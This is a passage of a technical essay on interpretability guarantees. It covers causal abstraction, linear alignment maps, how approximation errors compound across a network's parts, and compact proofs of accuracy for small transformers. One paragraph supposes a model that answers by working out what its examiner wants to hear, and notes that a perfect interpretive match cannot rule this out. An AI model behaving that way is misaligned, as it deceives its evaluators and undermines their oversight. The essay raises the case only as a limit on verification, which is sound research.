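The usual reply to the triviality theorem is to allow only linear alignment maps, such as rotations. This rules out the answer table, because a linear map has far too few adjustable numbers to send every combination wherever we like. The justification is the linear representation hypothesis, which is that networks encode information in linear subspaces (directions or planes in the space of neuron values).

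One reason to believe the hypothesis is that each layer of a network begins by multiplying its input by a matrix, so it can read a linearly encoded variable in a single step but would need extra computation to decode something like the answer table. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) also list tasks from arithmetic to factual recall in which researchers have located variables with linear maps, and say they know of no variable in a pretrained large language model that turned out to have a non-linear representation.

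Small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence of symbols stored each symbol's identity as a direction and its position as a magnitude, which no linear map can separate. Sutter and colleagues also doubt that language models' representations are always linear, pointing out that some models represent the days of the week on a circle. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a circle lies in a plane, and a linear map can isolate a plane even though it can't reduce the circle to a single direction.

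The training runs also offer some support. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model began to learn the name task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer non-linear map fitted the model almost perfectly at every stage, including before training, while the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly as the model's performance did. Sutter and colleagues find it intuitive to read this as evidence for linear representations, but say they can't turn the intuition into an argument. In some cases, even the linear maps scored higher than the model, which suggests that they too had learned part of the task.

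So the hypothesis is an empirical generalisation, and any guarantee that relies on it is uncertain too. Even if it is true, linear maps don't single out one algorithm. Consider a pass-through network, whose three hidden neurons copy a, b and c, and whose output neuron adds them. It never computes a partial sum. But we can rotate the coordinates so that one axis measures a + b and the other two measure a − b and c. If the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 9), replacing the base's value on the a + b axis with the source's gives the output 12, as predicted by the algorithm that adds a and b first. A different rotation gives an axis for b + c, and swapping that value gives 15, as predicted by the algorithm that adds b and c first. A third rotation does the same for a + c. All three algorithms pass every interchange test, for all real numbers and not just digits.

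A rule that allows linear maps would also allow every explanation that Méloux and colleagues counted. Their 159 mappings use the neurons as they are, and leaving neurons unchanged is the simplest linear map.

### What an explanation should predict

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but dispute its importance. Decades ago, Hilary Putnam and John Searle similarly argued that on a naive account of computation, which puts few restrictions on how physical states map to computational ones, claims that a system runs a particular program become trivial. Geiger and colleagues define implementation relative to a class of permitted maps. They accept that if all maps are permitted, a network does implement every algorithm for its task, because each map provides a way to control the network through the algorithm's variables.

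But in their view, an implementation need not be a good explanation. We almost always want an explanation to help us predict what a network will do on inputs we haven't tried, after further training, or on variants of a task that we never fully defined. An algorithm helps with this only if the network handles new inputs the way the algorithm does. They cite an experiment by Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how models would behave on altered versions of a task. For example, a model that judges whether a price lies between two numbers might be given the price in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

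This requirement counts somewhat against the maps in the triviality experiments. When the test sentences in the name task used names that hadn't appeared during the map's training, interchange accuracy was low. But the test inputs have to differ in kind from the training inputs, because the non-linear maps did well on randomly held-out ordinary examples.

Sutter and colleagues used gradient descent to find excellent maps for the name task and for all but one of the algorithms in the object task. The exception copies the first object and then computes the answer in a single step. Its score stayed at around 50 per cent with every type of map, and further experiments suggested that the maps were too small. Geiger and colleagues therefore overstate their case when they write that Sutter and colleagues couldn't learn the required maps even with multi-layered reversible networks.

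The theorem's own map works on every input by construction, including new ones, but it is hard to find from a limited sample. Requiring a map to generalise therefore amounts to requiring that people can fit it on little data. This favours simple maps and simple algorithms, much as description length does. It doesn't single out one of the three ways of adding digits in the pass-through network, because they are equally simple and generalise equally well. Geiger and colleagues don't claim that it would, and they expect the right restrictions on maps to vary between systems and tasks.

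### Different circuits with one mechanism

Some of the apparent rivals may not be rivals. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which a model has to continue a repeated sequence. They divided the vocabulary into four bands, from rare to common tokens, and added a control condition that sampled tokens by frequency. They then used an automated method to search for a circuit by removing connections that had little effect on the output. Three runs per condition on each of five Pythia models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters, produced 75 circuits.

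The circuits differed between bands, and those for rare tokens were larger, but these differences do not show that the models copy rare and common tokens by different mechanisms. Connections that the method had selected for only one band also helped in the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. In interchange interventions, internal values from one band could replace those from another. Even repeated runs within a band gave different circuits that did the same job.

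To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. The models had to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. In six of these models, they confirmed that the rules relied on different components, and their method then detected the difference. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement in the Pythia models gave results similar to those for copying. The tests could have missed very small differences, and they didn't cover specialisation at particular token positions or in features within a component.

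When scoring a circuit, many studies keep all the outgoing connections of any component in it, rather than only the selected connections. This raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and made it harder to see that differently wired circuits do the same job.

The study gives a reason to be cautious about large circuit counts, since thousands of circuits might be samples from one redundant mechanism. It suggests reporting the connections that recur across runs instead of any single circuit. The study shows that the circuits are interchangeable, but it does not establish which algorithm they carry out. Two different algorithms matched the XOR network, and merging equivalent circuits would still leave both as matches.

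### Whether wiring can decide

The component-level condition is a more promising way to exclude artificial matches, because it restricts the wiring and not just the results of interventions. It rules out the answer-table construction for the digits, in which every coordinate identifies the whole input, even the coordinates that the algorithm's variable doesn't use. Information about *a* therefore reaches the output through those coordinates without passing through *s*, which the condition forbids. This doesn't prove that every other complicated map would fail.

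In the pass-through network, however, all three algorithms meet the condition. After the rotation that provides an axis for a + b, the output depends only on that axis and on c, so the wiring is exactly what the corresponding algorithm requires. The same is true of the other two rotations. The ambiguity remains because addition can be grouped in any order, and a network that adds everything at once uses no particular grouping. The natural conclusion is that it uses none of the three algorithms, but no test in this section leads to that conclusion.

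None of the replies restores uniqueness. How much this matters depends on the guarantee we want. Méloux and colleagues suggest that several valid explanations may be acceptable if people need them only for prediction and control. This is right for guarantees about outputs, because if an algorithm matches a network on every input, anything we prove about the algorithm's outputs is also true of the network's. For example, we can use any of the three ways of adding digits to prove that the pass-through network never outputs more than 27.

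A perfect match between an algorithm and a network does not by itself guarantee that the network uses that algorithm. Suppose one algorithm answers questions by recalling facts, another by working out what its examiner wants to hear, and both give the same answers on every input we consider. If we allow all alignment maps, a network that meets the theorem's assumptions and gives those answers matches both algorithms, so a perfect match with the fact-recalling algorithm is no evidence against the other. Linear maps that keep working on new kinds of input might distinguish the two, but only if this particular network represents the relevant variables linearly, which we would have to establish separately.

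## How errors in the parts add up in the whole

The algorithms that matched the pass-through network matched it exactly, but explanations of trained networks usually fit only approximately. If every explained part equals the real one, we can substitute the parts one after another without changing the composite. Errors in approximate explanations can add up, so 100 substitutions that each shift the output by 0.01 can shift it by 1 in total.

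### A bound for parts in sequence

Suppose a network runs the parts f₁, f₂, …, fₙ in sequence, and an explanation replaces them with g₁, g₂, …, gₙ. We make two assumptions:

- Each explained part is within ε of the real one, so |fₖ(y) − gₖ(y)| ≤ ε for every state y.
- Each real part stretches distances by at most a factor L, so |fₖ(x) − fₖ(y)| ≤ L·|x − y|.

Mathematicians call L a Lipschitz constant. It is 2 for doubling, 1 for ReLU and 0.5 for halving.

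The network and the explanation start from the same input. After k parts, the network is in state xₖ and the explanation in state yₖ, at a distance eₖ from each other. Part k + 1 then takes the network to fₖ₊₁(xₖ) and the explanation to gₖ₊₁(yₖ). We can compare both with fₖ₊₁(yₖ), which is what the real part would do with the explanation's state. The network's new state is at most L·eₖ away from this value, because both come from the same real part. The explanation's new state is at most ε away from it. A detour is never shorter than the direct route (the triangle inequality), so

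eₖ₊₁ ≤ L·eₖ + ε.

Since e₀ = 0, the error is at most ε after one part and ε(1 + L) after two. After n parts,

eₙ ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹).

For twelve parts, the result depends heavily on L:

| L | Bound on the error when ε = 0.01 | ε needed for a bound of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.0008 |
| 2 | 40.95 | 0.0000024 |

The error can be as large as the last bound allows. If every part computes 2x + 0.01 and the explanation of every part is "doubles", the network turns 0 into 40.95 while the explanation gives 0. For an input of 1, the outputs are 4,136.95 and 4,096, which differ by 1 per cent. Whether the explanation is good enough therefore depends on which inputs matter and how precise the answer has to be.

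The bound can also be far larger than the actual error. For example, suppose we run twelve copies of the |x| network in sequence, each explained to within 0.01. If we measure the distance between two pairs of numbers by the larger of the two differences, the "add" box has L = 2 and the other boxes have L = 1. Multiplying these factors gives L = 2 for each copy and a bound of 40.95. But |x| never increases the distance between two numbers, so if we treat each copy as a single box, it has L = 1 and the bound is 0.12. A large bound is therefore not evidence that an explanation is bad, since it may result from dividing the network into boxes that are too small.

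In a transformer, each component adds an update to the residual stream. If the update stretches distances by at most K, the whole step stretches them by at most 1 + K. Even with K = 0.1, the error bound grows noticeably. Twelve layers have 24 such steps, so ε = 0.01 gives a bound of about 0.88. Attention also multiplies internal values by one another. Changing a by 0.01 changes the product ab by 0.01·b, and b can be arbitrarily large, so we have to restrict the states before any finite L can hold.

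*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) includes this restriction in its definitions. It bounds how far a small change to the user's input can spread through a sequence of processing steps around a language model. Each step has a certified gain, which plays the role of L, and a margin within which the gain holds. The certificates combine into one inequality for the whole pipeline, which applies only if the change is within each step's margin when it reaches that step.

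The certificates for an agent's actions have a gain of zero, meaning that changes within the margin don't affect the action. Discrete decisions can therefore stop errors from accumulating. This also applies to a language model's top prediction. If the explanation's score for every word is within 0.12 of the model's, and the top word leads by more than 0.24, both pick the same word.

Exponential growth with depth also appears in learning theory. *Sample Complexity of Scientific Discovery* (2026) studies formulas built as trees of simple operations. Its bound for trees of depth d contains a factor that includes a Lipschitz constant and is raised to the power d − 1. The same accumulation matters when proving a trained model's accuracy and when trying to verify language models block by block.

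### States the network never visits

The derivation used ε at yₖ, the state the explanation produces. The real network may never be in that state, so testing the explanation on the network's own states doesn't establish the first assumption.

Suppose the first part of a network passes on whole numbers unchanged and the second computes |x|. We explain the second part with a lookup table for whole numbers, which returns 0 for any other input. The table makes no errors on the states that the network produces. But suppose our explanation of the first part gives 3.01 instead of 3. The table then returns 0, while the network outputs 3. On the network's own states, each explanation is within 0.01 of the part it describes, and neither part of the network increases the distance between inputs. Yet the total error is 3, instead of the 0.02 we would expect from adding the two error bounds.

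We can avoid this by comparing with gₖ₊₁(xₖ) instead, which is the explained part's output on the network's state. The same argument then works with ε measured only at states the network visits, provided L bounds the stretching of the *explained* parts. The lookup table fails this condition because it sends 3 and 3.01 to 3 and 0, a stretch by a factor of 300. This version seems more practical to me because people can choose explanations simple enough to have a known L. The bound ε must still hold at every state the network reaches on the inputs covered, not just at those in a sample.

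Gauderis and colleagues claim that reconstructing every part recovers the behaviour of the whole. For a positive tolerance, this claim depends on the number of parts and a limit on how much each part can stretch an error, but their definition of compositional faithfulness includes neither. With twelve parts in sequence that each double their input, an explanation could meet a tolerance of 0.01 at every part and still be wrong by 40.95 overall. Even the lookup table passes if we measure the error only on naturally occurring inputs.

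Accumulated error probably helps explain why the 18-layer model's predictions changed so often once transcoders replaced its MLPs. Researchers can always compare the finished explanation directly with the whole network, and it would be unwise not to. But the evidence then comes from that comparison, so the guarantee no longer comes from the parts.

The derivation also relied on the triangle inequality. Gauderis and colleagues mention the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence as a possible measure of error, and it doesn't satisfy this inequality.

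### Two air conditioners

Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, show how badly this can go wrong when people simplify a model in stages. Their model M describes a room with two air conditioners. Each has settings from 1 to 100, chosen independently and uniformly, and the temperature T also runs from 1 to 100. The probability that T = n is proportional to

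- 1/n² if both air conditioners are set to 100,
- 1/n³ if only the first is set to 100,
- 1/100ⁿ if the first has any other setting.

The first simplification, M′, removes the influence of the second air conditioner and otherwise stays as close to M as possible. The second, M″, also removes the influence of the first air conditioner. Rischel and Weichwald then ask what each model predicts when somebody sets both air conditioners to 100.

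They measure the disagreement with the KL divergence. For a reference distribution p and an approximation q, this is

D(p|q) = Σ p(x)·ln(p(x)/q(x)),

the average log ratio of the two probabilities, weighted by p. The divergence between M and M′ is 0.22, and between M′ and M″ it is 0.39. Both look acceptable, and one might expect the total to be at most 0.61. In fact, the divergence between M and M″ is 1.52.

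The predictions differ just as much. The probability of a temperature above 1 is 39 per cent in M, about 17 per cent in M′ and about 1.2 per cent in M″. (Rischel and Weichwald print 0.01 per cent for M″, but that doesn't match their distributions.) The second step's divergence is only 0.39 because it weights each temperature by its probability in M′, where high temperatures are already fairly rare. They are much more common in M, so averaging the second step's log ratios with M's probabilities gives 1.30 instead. Adding the first step's 0.22 gives the full 1.52.

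No general formula can bound the total divergence using only the divergences of the two steps. Consider three distributions on the whole numbers 1, 2, 3, …, with probabilities proportional to 1/2ˣ, 1/x³ and 1/x². When 1/2ˣ approximates 1/x³, the terms of the divergence shrink roughly like x/x³ = 1/x², so their sum is finite, as it is when 1/x³ approximates 1/x². But when 1/2ˣ approximates 1/x², the terms shrink only like 1/x, and the sum is infinite. Rischel and Weichwald mix such distributions and cut them off at a large number to prove that the total can exceed any number we choose, even when the divergences of both steps are below any threshold we set.

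### A measure under which errors add

They solve this by measuring error with the Jensen–Shannon distance. If we toss a fair coin to choose one of two distributions and draw a value from it, the distance is the square root of the information that the value gives, on average, about the coin toss. It is zero if the distributions are identical and largest if a single value is always enough to tell which one it came from. For two models that each turn an input into a distribution, the error is the largest distance between their outputs over all inputs.

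Under this measure, the two simplifications have errors of 0.2 and 0.22, and the combined error is 0.37, which is below their sum of 0.42. Two properties make this work. One is the triangle inequality. The other is that passing two distributions through the same further step can't make them easier to tell apart, since any processing of a value can only lose information about the coin. Rischel and Weichwald say that composition is *short*, meaning that it doesn't stretch distances. Together, these properties give

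d(f₁∘g₁, f₂∘g₂) ≤ d(f₁, f₂) + d(g₁, g₂).

This is the earlier bound with L = 1, so twelve parts with errors of 0.01 have a combined error of at most 0.12. We can also use it to check a new simplification against the previous one instead of the original. If a model is within 0.2 of reality and a simpler one is within 0.1 of that model, we know without new experiments that the simpler one is within 0.3 of reality.

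The remedy doesn't carry over well to the inside of a network. Most networks compute their internal values without randomness, so a single draw distinguishes a neuron that always outputs 3 from an explanation that always outputs 3.01. The Jensen–Shannon distance between them is therefore as large as it can be, the same as between 3 and 300. To count 3.01 as nearly right, we need a distance that depends on how far apart the numbers are. Rischel and Weichwald discuss such distances and point out that errors then add only if every map is short, meaning that it never increases the distance between two points. Their counterexample sends two points at distance 1 to two points at distance 2, as any box that doubles its input does.

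The Jensen–Shannon distance is better suited to steps that choose at random from a finite set, such as a language model sampling its next word. But the bound obtained by adding the errors can still become uninformative. If each of 1,000 sampled words contributes an error of up to 0.01, the bound is 10, but the distance can never exceed 1.

### Correct steps with an incorrect composite

Even with a well-behaved distance, we can miss errors by comparing the wrong effects. In *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*, Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2023) confirm that errors measured by Jensen–Shannon distance add when we simplify a model repeatedly. But they prove that a simplified model can be exactly right about the effect of X on Y and of Y on Z, and still be wrong about the effect of X on Z.

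Suppose a fair coin toss sets X to 0 or 1, and both Y and Z copy X. The simplified model is a chain from X to Y to Z with no direct arrow from X to Z, where Y copies X and Z is a fresh coin toss regardless of Y. If we set X, the chain predicts Y correctly. If we set Y, the real Z still copies X, which is a fair coin toss, so the chain gives the right probabilities for Z. But if we set X to 1, the real Z is always 1, while the chain predicts 1 only half the time.

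A transformer's residual stream provides direct routes of this kind past almost every component. The basic bound still holds, because it requires each box to include every wire running through its stage, including those that bypass a component. The problem arises when researchers measure effects between pairs of variables and then chain the results. The two effects come from different experiments, one that sets X and one that sets Y, and chaining them loses track of how they are related. As Zennaro and colleagues explain, this is not a failure of composition itself.

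Similarly, testing components one at a time can miss what happens when several are changed at once. Suppose V and W both copy a fair coin, and Y is their XOR. If we set either V or W alone, Y is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so a simplified model in which Y is a coin toss passes both tests. But if we set V to 1 and W to 0 together, Y is always 1, and the simplified model fails.

Because the errors don't compose, Zennaro and colleagues can't reduce a test of several variables to tests of single ones. A full check has to consider every way to choose one group of variables to set and a separate group to observe, and ten variables already give 57,002 such pairs. One of their alternatives requires less computation because it tests each variable only against its immediate causes. In the coin example, it would test the effects of X on Y and of Y on Z, and find no error.

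*Obstructions to Compositionality* (Puca, Hadzihasanovic and colleagues, 2023) studies what descriptions of parts leave out. One of its examples concerns paths in a graph made by joining two smaller graphs, which we can picture as the banks of a river with three bridges. On the north bank, one road leads from the start to bridge 1, and another connects bridges 2 and 3. On the south bank, one road connects bridges 1 and 2, and another leads from bridge 3 to the destination. If we summarise the north bank as "the start leads to bridge 1" and the south bank as "bridge 3 leads to the destination", we leave out the roads between bridges and miss the route to the destination, which crosses the river three times.

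Puca and colleagues describe such a summary as a lax functor. Every route that we can derive from the parts exists in the whole, but the whole may also have routes that we can't derive, which an ordinary functor would rule out. They classify what is missing as a set of obstructions, ordered by which ones would disappear if we removed another. This example has one obstruction, the missing route, which disappears if we merge bridges 1 and 3 on the north bank.

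The classification identifies what the summaries miss but doesn't measure how much it matters, and Puca and colleagues describe their examples as proofs of concept. This gap is especially relevant to claims of absence, because a route may exist even if the summaries show none. A single pass through a transformer can't go back and forth like the traveller, but an AI agent can, since its output may later return as input.

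### Certifying combinations from data on their parts

Similarly, a language model may know who wrote a novel and where that author was born, but fail when asked where the novel's author was born. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, by Khandelwal and Pavlick, confirms that modern models still have this gap. A model that can compute f(x) and g(z) separately may still fail to compute g(f(x)). This doesn't contradict any theorem about functors, because f and g here are answers to separate prompts, and nothing forces the model to run one after the other when it gets the combined question.

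In *When Does Composition Compose?*, Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and Shastry propose a theory of when models handle new combinations correctly. It follows the style of PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning theory, in which a guarantee bounds the error by ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Their central notion, (ε, δ)-compositional faithfulness, measures how closely a model's operation for combining internal representations matches the true structure of the task.

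Faithful models provably need exponentially fewer training examples than unconstrained ones. Three terms bound the error on new combinations, one each for the quality of the representation, its reliability and the limited amount of data. A further theorem gives the strength of regularisation (a penalty applied during training) below which the compositional structure collapses. The most relevant result for guarantees is a "safety radius" that can be computed without observing any new combinations.

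Such a certificate requires strong assumptions. The task must have a true compositional structure, and the model must combine its representations in a way that mirrors that structure closely enough. PAC arguments also usually assume that the examples are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. Data on the parts alone can't show that the model combines them faithfully. Suppose a and b each indicate whether a different concept is present (1) or absent (0), and we add the neuron ReLU(a + b − 1) to a model. The neuron outputs 0 unless both concepts are present, so the data on single concepts are the same with or without it. When both are present, it outputs 1 and can change the model's answer. A certificate computed from the single-concept data would be the same for both models, so the faithfulness assumption has to exclude the one with the extra neuron.

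Karuturi and colleagues report support for their results on several benchmarks, including SCAN, where a model translates commands such as "jump twice" into actions, and HotpotQA, where it combines facts from several documents. They also audited two open-weight language models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B. If data on the parts can predict which combinations will fail, the audit is useful as a warning. But successful predictions on benchmarks don't prove that the assumption holds for a particular model on untried combinations. "Safety" also has a narrow meaning here, since a model that combines concepts correctly can still do harm.

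*The Spurious Composition Problem*, a companion paper by Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues, describes one way the assumption can fail. The representation of one part can leak information about the parts that occurred with it, and the paper relates less leakage to more success on new combinations. The animal classifier that treated bears as evidence of whiteness would have such a leak, so we would expect it to struggle with a brown bear.

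### Keeping account of the errors

Category theory helps here mainly by identifying measures of error that compose. It uses categories with a distance between any two arrows that share a source and target, where the error of a composite is at most the sum of the errors of its parts. Rischel and Weichwald prove that random processes between finite sets form such a category under the Jensen–Shannon distance. Functions between lists of numbers don't form one under the ordinary distance unless we exclude every function that moves some pair of points farther apart.

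If we don't want to exclude them, we can label each box with a pair (ε, L) and compose the labels along with the boxes. A box labelled (ε₁, L₁) followed by one labelled (ε₂, L₂) gets the label

(L₂ε₁ + ε₂, L₁L₂).

Twelve boxes labelled (0.01, 2) give (40.95, 4,096), the same bound as before. Grouping the boxes differently doesn't change the result, so the labels themselves form a category.

The rule for combining labels is the same for every network, but the numbers in the labels, ε and L, depend on the trained weights. Designers can force L to be at most 1, but then no part can double a difference, even where the task requires it. For a network that is already trained, we have to find ε and L from its weights. The rule still holds if they are large, but they may be too large for the bound to be useful.

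## Turning an interpretation into a proof of accuracy

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use interpretations of small trained networks to prove lower bounds on the networks' accuracy from their weights. They call a proof compact if checking it takes much less work than running the network on every input.

### The form of the theorem

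The theorem has the form

E[f(l, M(t))] ≥ b.

Here M is one trained model with fixed weights, t is an input drawn from a stated distribution, l is the correct answer, and f scores the model's output. If f is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the left side is the model's accuracy, and b is a lower bound on it.

The proof combines a computation C, which takes the weights and returns a number, with a mathematical argument Q that, for any weights, this number is no higher than the true expected score. People write Q once for the architecture, then run C on the trained weights to get b. Q is short compared with the run of C, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in that run. They don't count the work of finding the interpretation.

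Because Q holds for all weights, a mistaken interpretation can make the bound low but not false. At one extreme, C ignores the weights and returns 0, a valid but useless bound for any model. At the other, C runs the model on every input and returns its exact accuracy. Running the model on only some inputs raises the bound in proportion to the number of correct answers, so an interpretation is useful only if it improves on this baseline.

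An interpretation leaves parts of the model unexplained, and the proof has to allow for them. Researchers usually test whether a part is unimportant by ablation, which means replacing its values with zeros, averages or values from other inputs. Gross and colleagues use a worst-case ablation, which replaces them with the values that would hurt the score most. Suppose the explained parts put the right answer 5 points ahead, and the unexplained parts can move each answer's score by at most 1. The right answer still leads by at least 3, so the model gets this input right. If the unexplained parts could move each score by 3, the lead might vanish, and the proof would have to count the model's answer as wrong even if it is right.

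The theorem bounds an average, but Gross told Filan (2025), in *40 - Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, that the method adapts easily to other targets. The proofs divide the inputs into cases and bound the worst result in each, so one can use the same strategy to give dangerous cases more weight or to check whether any input fails, though the resulting bounds may be much worse.

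### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, which differed only in their random seeds, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each model had one layer with one attention head and no MLP, biases or normalisation. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The researchers chose four numbers because they could not run the brute-force proof on longer inputs. On average, the models got 99.92 per cent of the inputs right.

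In a model this simple, information reaches the output through three paths. The QK circuit determines how much the last position attends to each number. The OV circuit determines what the head copies from the numbers it attends to. The direct path carries the last number to the output without passing through the head. Multiplying out the weights turns each path into a 64-by-64 table, plus small corrections for position.

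These tables show how the models work. The attention a number receives grows steeply with its size, so 40 gets about 3.4 times as much attention as 39, and it hardly depends on the last number in the input. The head then raises the score of whatever number it attends to. This copying works for numbers above about 7, so it is unreliable only when all four numbers are very small, which happens in roughly 0.01 per cent of inputs. The direct path and position both contribute little. Removing the effect of position on attention changed average accuracy from 0.9992 to 0.9993.

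### A proof from three numbers at a time

The first shortcut is the cubic proof, which requires computation that grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. It examines only sequences with at most three distinct numbers, namely the maximum, the last number and one other.

To see why this is enough, take the input (12, 40, 25, 7) and any wrong answer. The model prefers 40 to the wrong answer if the difference between their scores,

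D = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃ + w₄v₄)/(w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄) + u,

is negative, where D is the wrong answer's score minus the right one's. Each wᵢ is a positive attention weight, vᵢ is what copying the i-th number adds to the difference, and u comes from the direct path. Multiplying by the sum of the weights doesn't change the sign, and it leaves four terms of the form wᵢ(vᵢ + u). Once we fix the last number, and if we ignore position, each term depends only on its own number. We can therefore write the sum as

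T₁₂ + T₄₀ + T₂₅ + T₇.

This is the average of 2T₁₂ + T₄₀ + T₇ and 2T₂₅ + T₄₀ + T₇, which are the sums for the simpler inputs (12, 40, 12, 7) and (25, 40, 25, 7). If the model gets both right, both sums are negative for every wrong answer. Their average is then negative too, so the model must also get (12, 40, 25, 7) right. The full proof handles position by assuming the worst order of the numbers before the last.

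Gross and colleagues estimate that the brute-force proof takes about 2⁴⁷ operations and the cubic proof about 2²⁵, about four million times fewer. The cubic proof certifies an average accuracy of 0.953, which is consistent with an error rate as high as 4.7 per cent. The models' actual error rate is 0.08 per cent.

### What the cheaper proofs lose

The other 100 of their 102 strategies consider two numbers at a time instead of every combination of three, bound different parts of the model separately and add the bounds. The result can be very loose. Suppose we want the smallest value of y + (z/100 − y), where y runs from 0 to 10 and z is 0 or 1. The true minimum is 0. Minimising y and the bracket separately gives 0 and −10, which add up to −10, because the first uses y = 0 and the second uses y = 10.

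Gross and colleagues avoid some of this loss by moving the predictable part of one term into the other. Averaged over z, the bracket is 0.005 − y. Adding this to y gives 0.005, and what remains of the bracket is never below −0.005, so the new bound is 0. This works when we know that the bracket depends much more on y than on z, which is the kind of fact an interpretation provides. Without this step, the accuracy bound from the basic sub-cubic proof falls from 0.702 to 0.349.

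| Proof | Average accuracy bound | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 0.9992 | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 0.953 | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 0.702 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Low-rank attention | 0.675 | 2²² | 2¹² |
| Quadratic attention | 0.316 | 2²¹ | 2¹² |
| Quadratic attention and direct path | 0.283 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |

The last two proofs use approximations for the attention table that need even less computation, and the last proof also does this for the direct path. In a model this small, they save almost no operations over the sub-cubic proof, but the accuracy bound falls by more than half. Some variants that treat errors in the direct path more crudely certify an accuracy of only 0.0000034, or about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs.

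The unexplained dimensionality of a proof is the number of values one would still have to measure to describe the model's behaviour completely, if the proof's assumptions about the model's structure were exactly right. A brute-force proof uses no assumptions about structure, so it leaves 2³⁰ values, one score for each combination of the 64⁴ inputs and 64 possible answers. The cubic proof uses the division into paths and leaves about 2¹⁴ values, roughly the number of entries in the three tables. Across the strategies, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained, which Gross and colleagues take as evidence that compact proofs require understanding. However, a false assumption can also lower the number, so the accuracy bound is needed to check whether the assumptions are true.

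The attention table provides a test of this. If attention depended only on the size of the attended number, every row of the table would be a multiple of a single row, and the table would have rank one. In the trained models, the strongest pattern in the table is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest, though the ratio varies from model to model. Gross and colleagues compared models under the same type of proof, which kept the proof length the same. They found that the bound was tighter where the table was closer to rank one, and so where the interpretation was more faithful. In the type of proof with the clearest trend, the ratio between the two strongest patterns accounted for 41 per cent of the variation in the bounds.

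The experimenters trained another 604 models on inputs of other lengths, and the method worked on those too. But they learned nothing qualitatively new about the models from the proofs, and they found no computationally efficient way to bound the copying path without multiplying out its table.

### Small errors that might line up

The main obstacle is the part of the weights that looks like noise. The attention table is a product of four matrices, each of which is a simple pattern plus a small, noise-like remainder. The remainder in the finished table is also small. But if we bound each matrix's remainder separately and assume that the remainders combine in the worst possible way, the error bound is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy bound becomes trivial.

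We can see the problem in a product of four 32-by-32 matrices whose entries are all 0.1 or −0.1. Each entry of the product is a sum of 32³ = 32,768 terms, and each term is 0.0001 or −0.0001. If the signs are random, most of the terms cancel, and a typical entry has a size of about 0.018. If all the terms have the same sign, the entry has a size of about 3.3, roughly 181 times as large. A proof that uses only the sizes of the matrix entries has to allow for 3.3.

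Gross and colleagues' slides for *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) give figures for the real leftovers. The quantity being bounded is the largest difference between two entries in the same row of the product, which limits how far the noise can shift attention from one number to another. Its exact value is about 1.8. Bounding part of the product separately gives about 5.7, and applying the easily computed bound at every multiplication gives about 97. Multiplying out the matrices would give 1.8, but the proof was meant to avoid that work. This is a concrete case of the general error bound for composed parts, and after only four matrices the worst-case bound is more than 50 times the exact value.

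Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason, one a human could understand, why such errors don't line up. For example, large numbers of random vectors with many entries are almost always nearly perpendicular to one another, so features stored along them barely interfere. Proving this for a particular collection means checking every pair, unless somebody has chosen the vectors systematically. In the interview with Filan, Gross distinguishes noise that does nothing anywhere in the network from noise that comes from other circuits doing useful work. Training might remove the first kind, but removing the second would damage the model.

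Gross says the project began as an attempt to obtain guarantees and gradually became a way to measure interpretations. Brute force quickly becomes impractical, even on this toy task. Gross estimates that checking every input of 20 numbers instead of four would take about as much computing as training GPT-4.

### Proofs that fail for half of the networks

The method has had a clear success as a measure. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements, so the networks have 14,400 possible inputs. Two earlier teams had reached different interpretations of networks trained on this task. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) thought that the networks multiply matrices that represent the rearrangements, while Stander and colleagues (2024)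 thought that individual neurons recognise certain subsets of rearrangements.

Wu and colleagues found structure that both had missed. Groups of neurons use a fixed set of points, such as five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions, and each rearrangement permutes those points. If a network followed this scheme exactly, its score for an answer would depend only on how that answer differs from the right one, whatever the two inputs were. This property is a form of equivariance, which these networks learned in training and satisfy only approximately.

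The proof uses the interpretation to build an idealised network that follows the scheme exactly. Because of the symmetry, running this network on one input gives the margin by which the right answer outscores the others on all 14,400. The proof then bounds how far the real network's scores can be from the idealised ones. Wherever the margin exceeds this bound, the real network must also be right.

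Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. The average accuracy bound was 50.4 per cent, but this is misleading because the bound was close to 100 per cent for about half of the networks and 0 for most of the others. They inspected the failures and found that many of these networks did not fit the explanation. In some, a direction that should have been the same for every neuron in a group varied. In others, some of the required pairs of points had no neurons. The average bound was 91.7 per cent among the 55 per cent of networks with neither defect.

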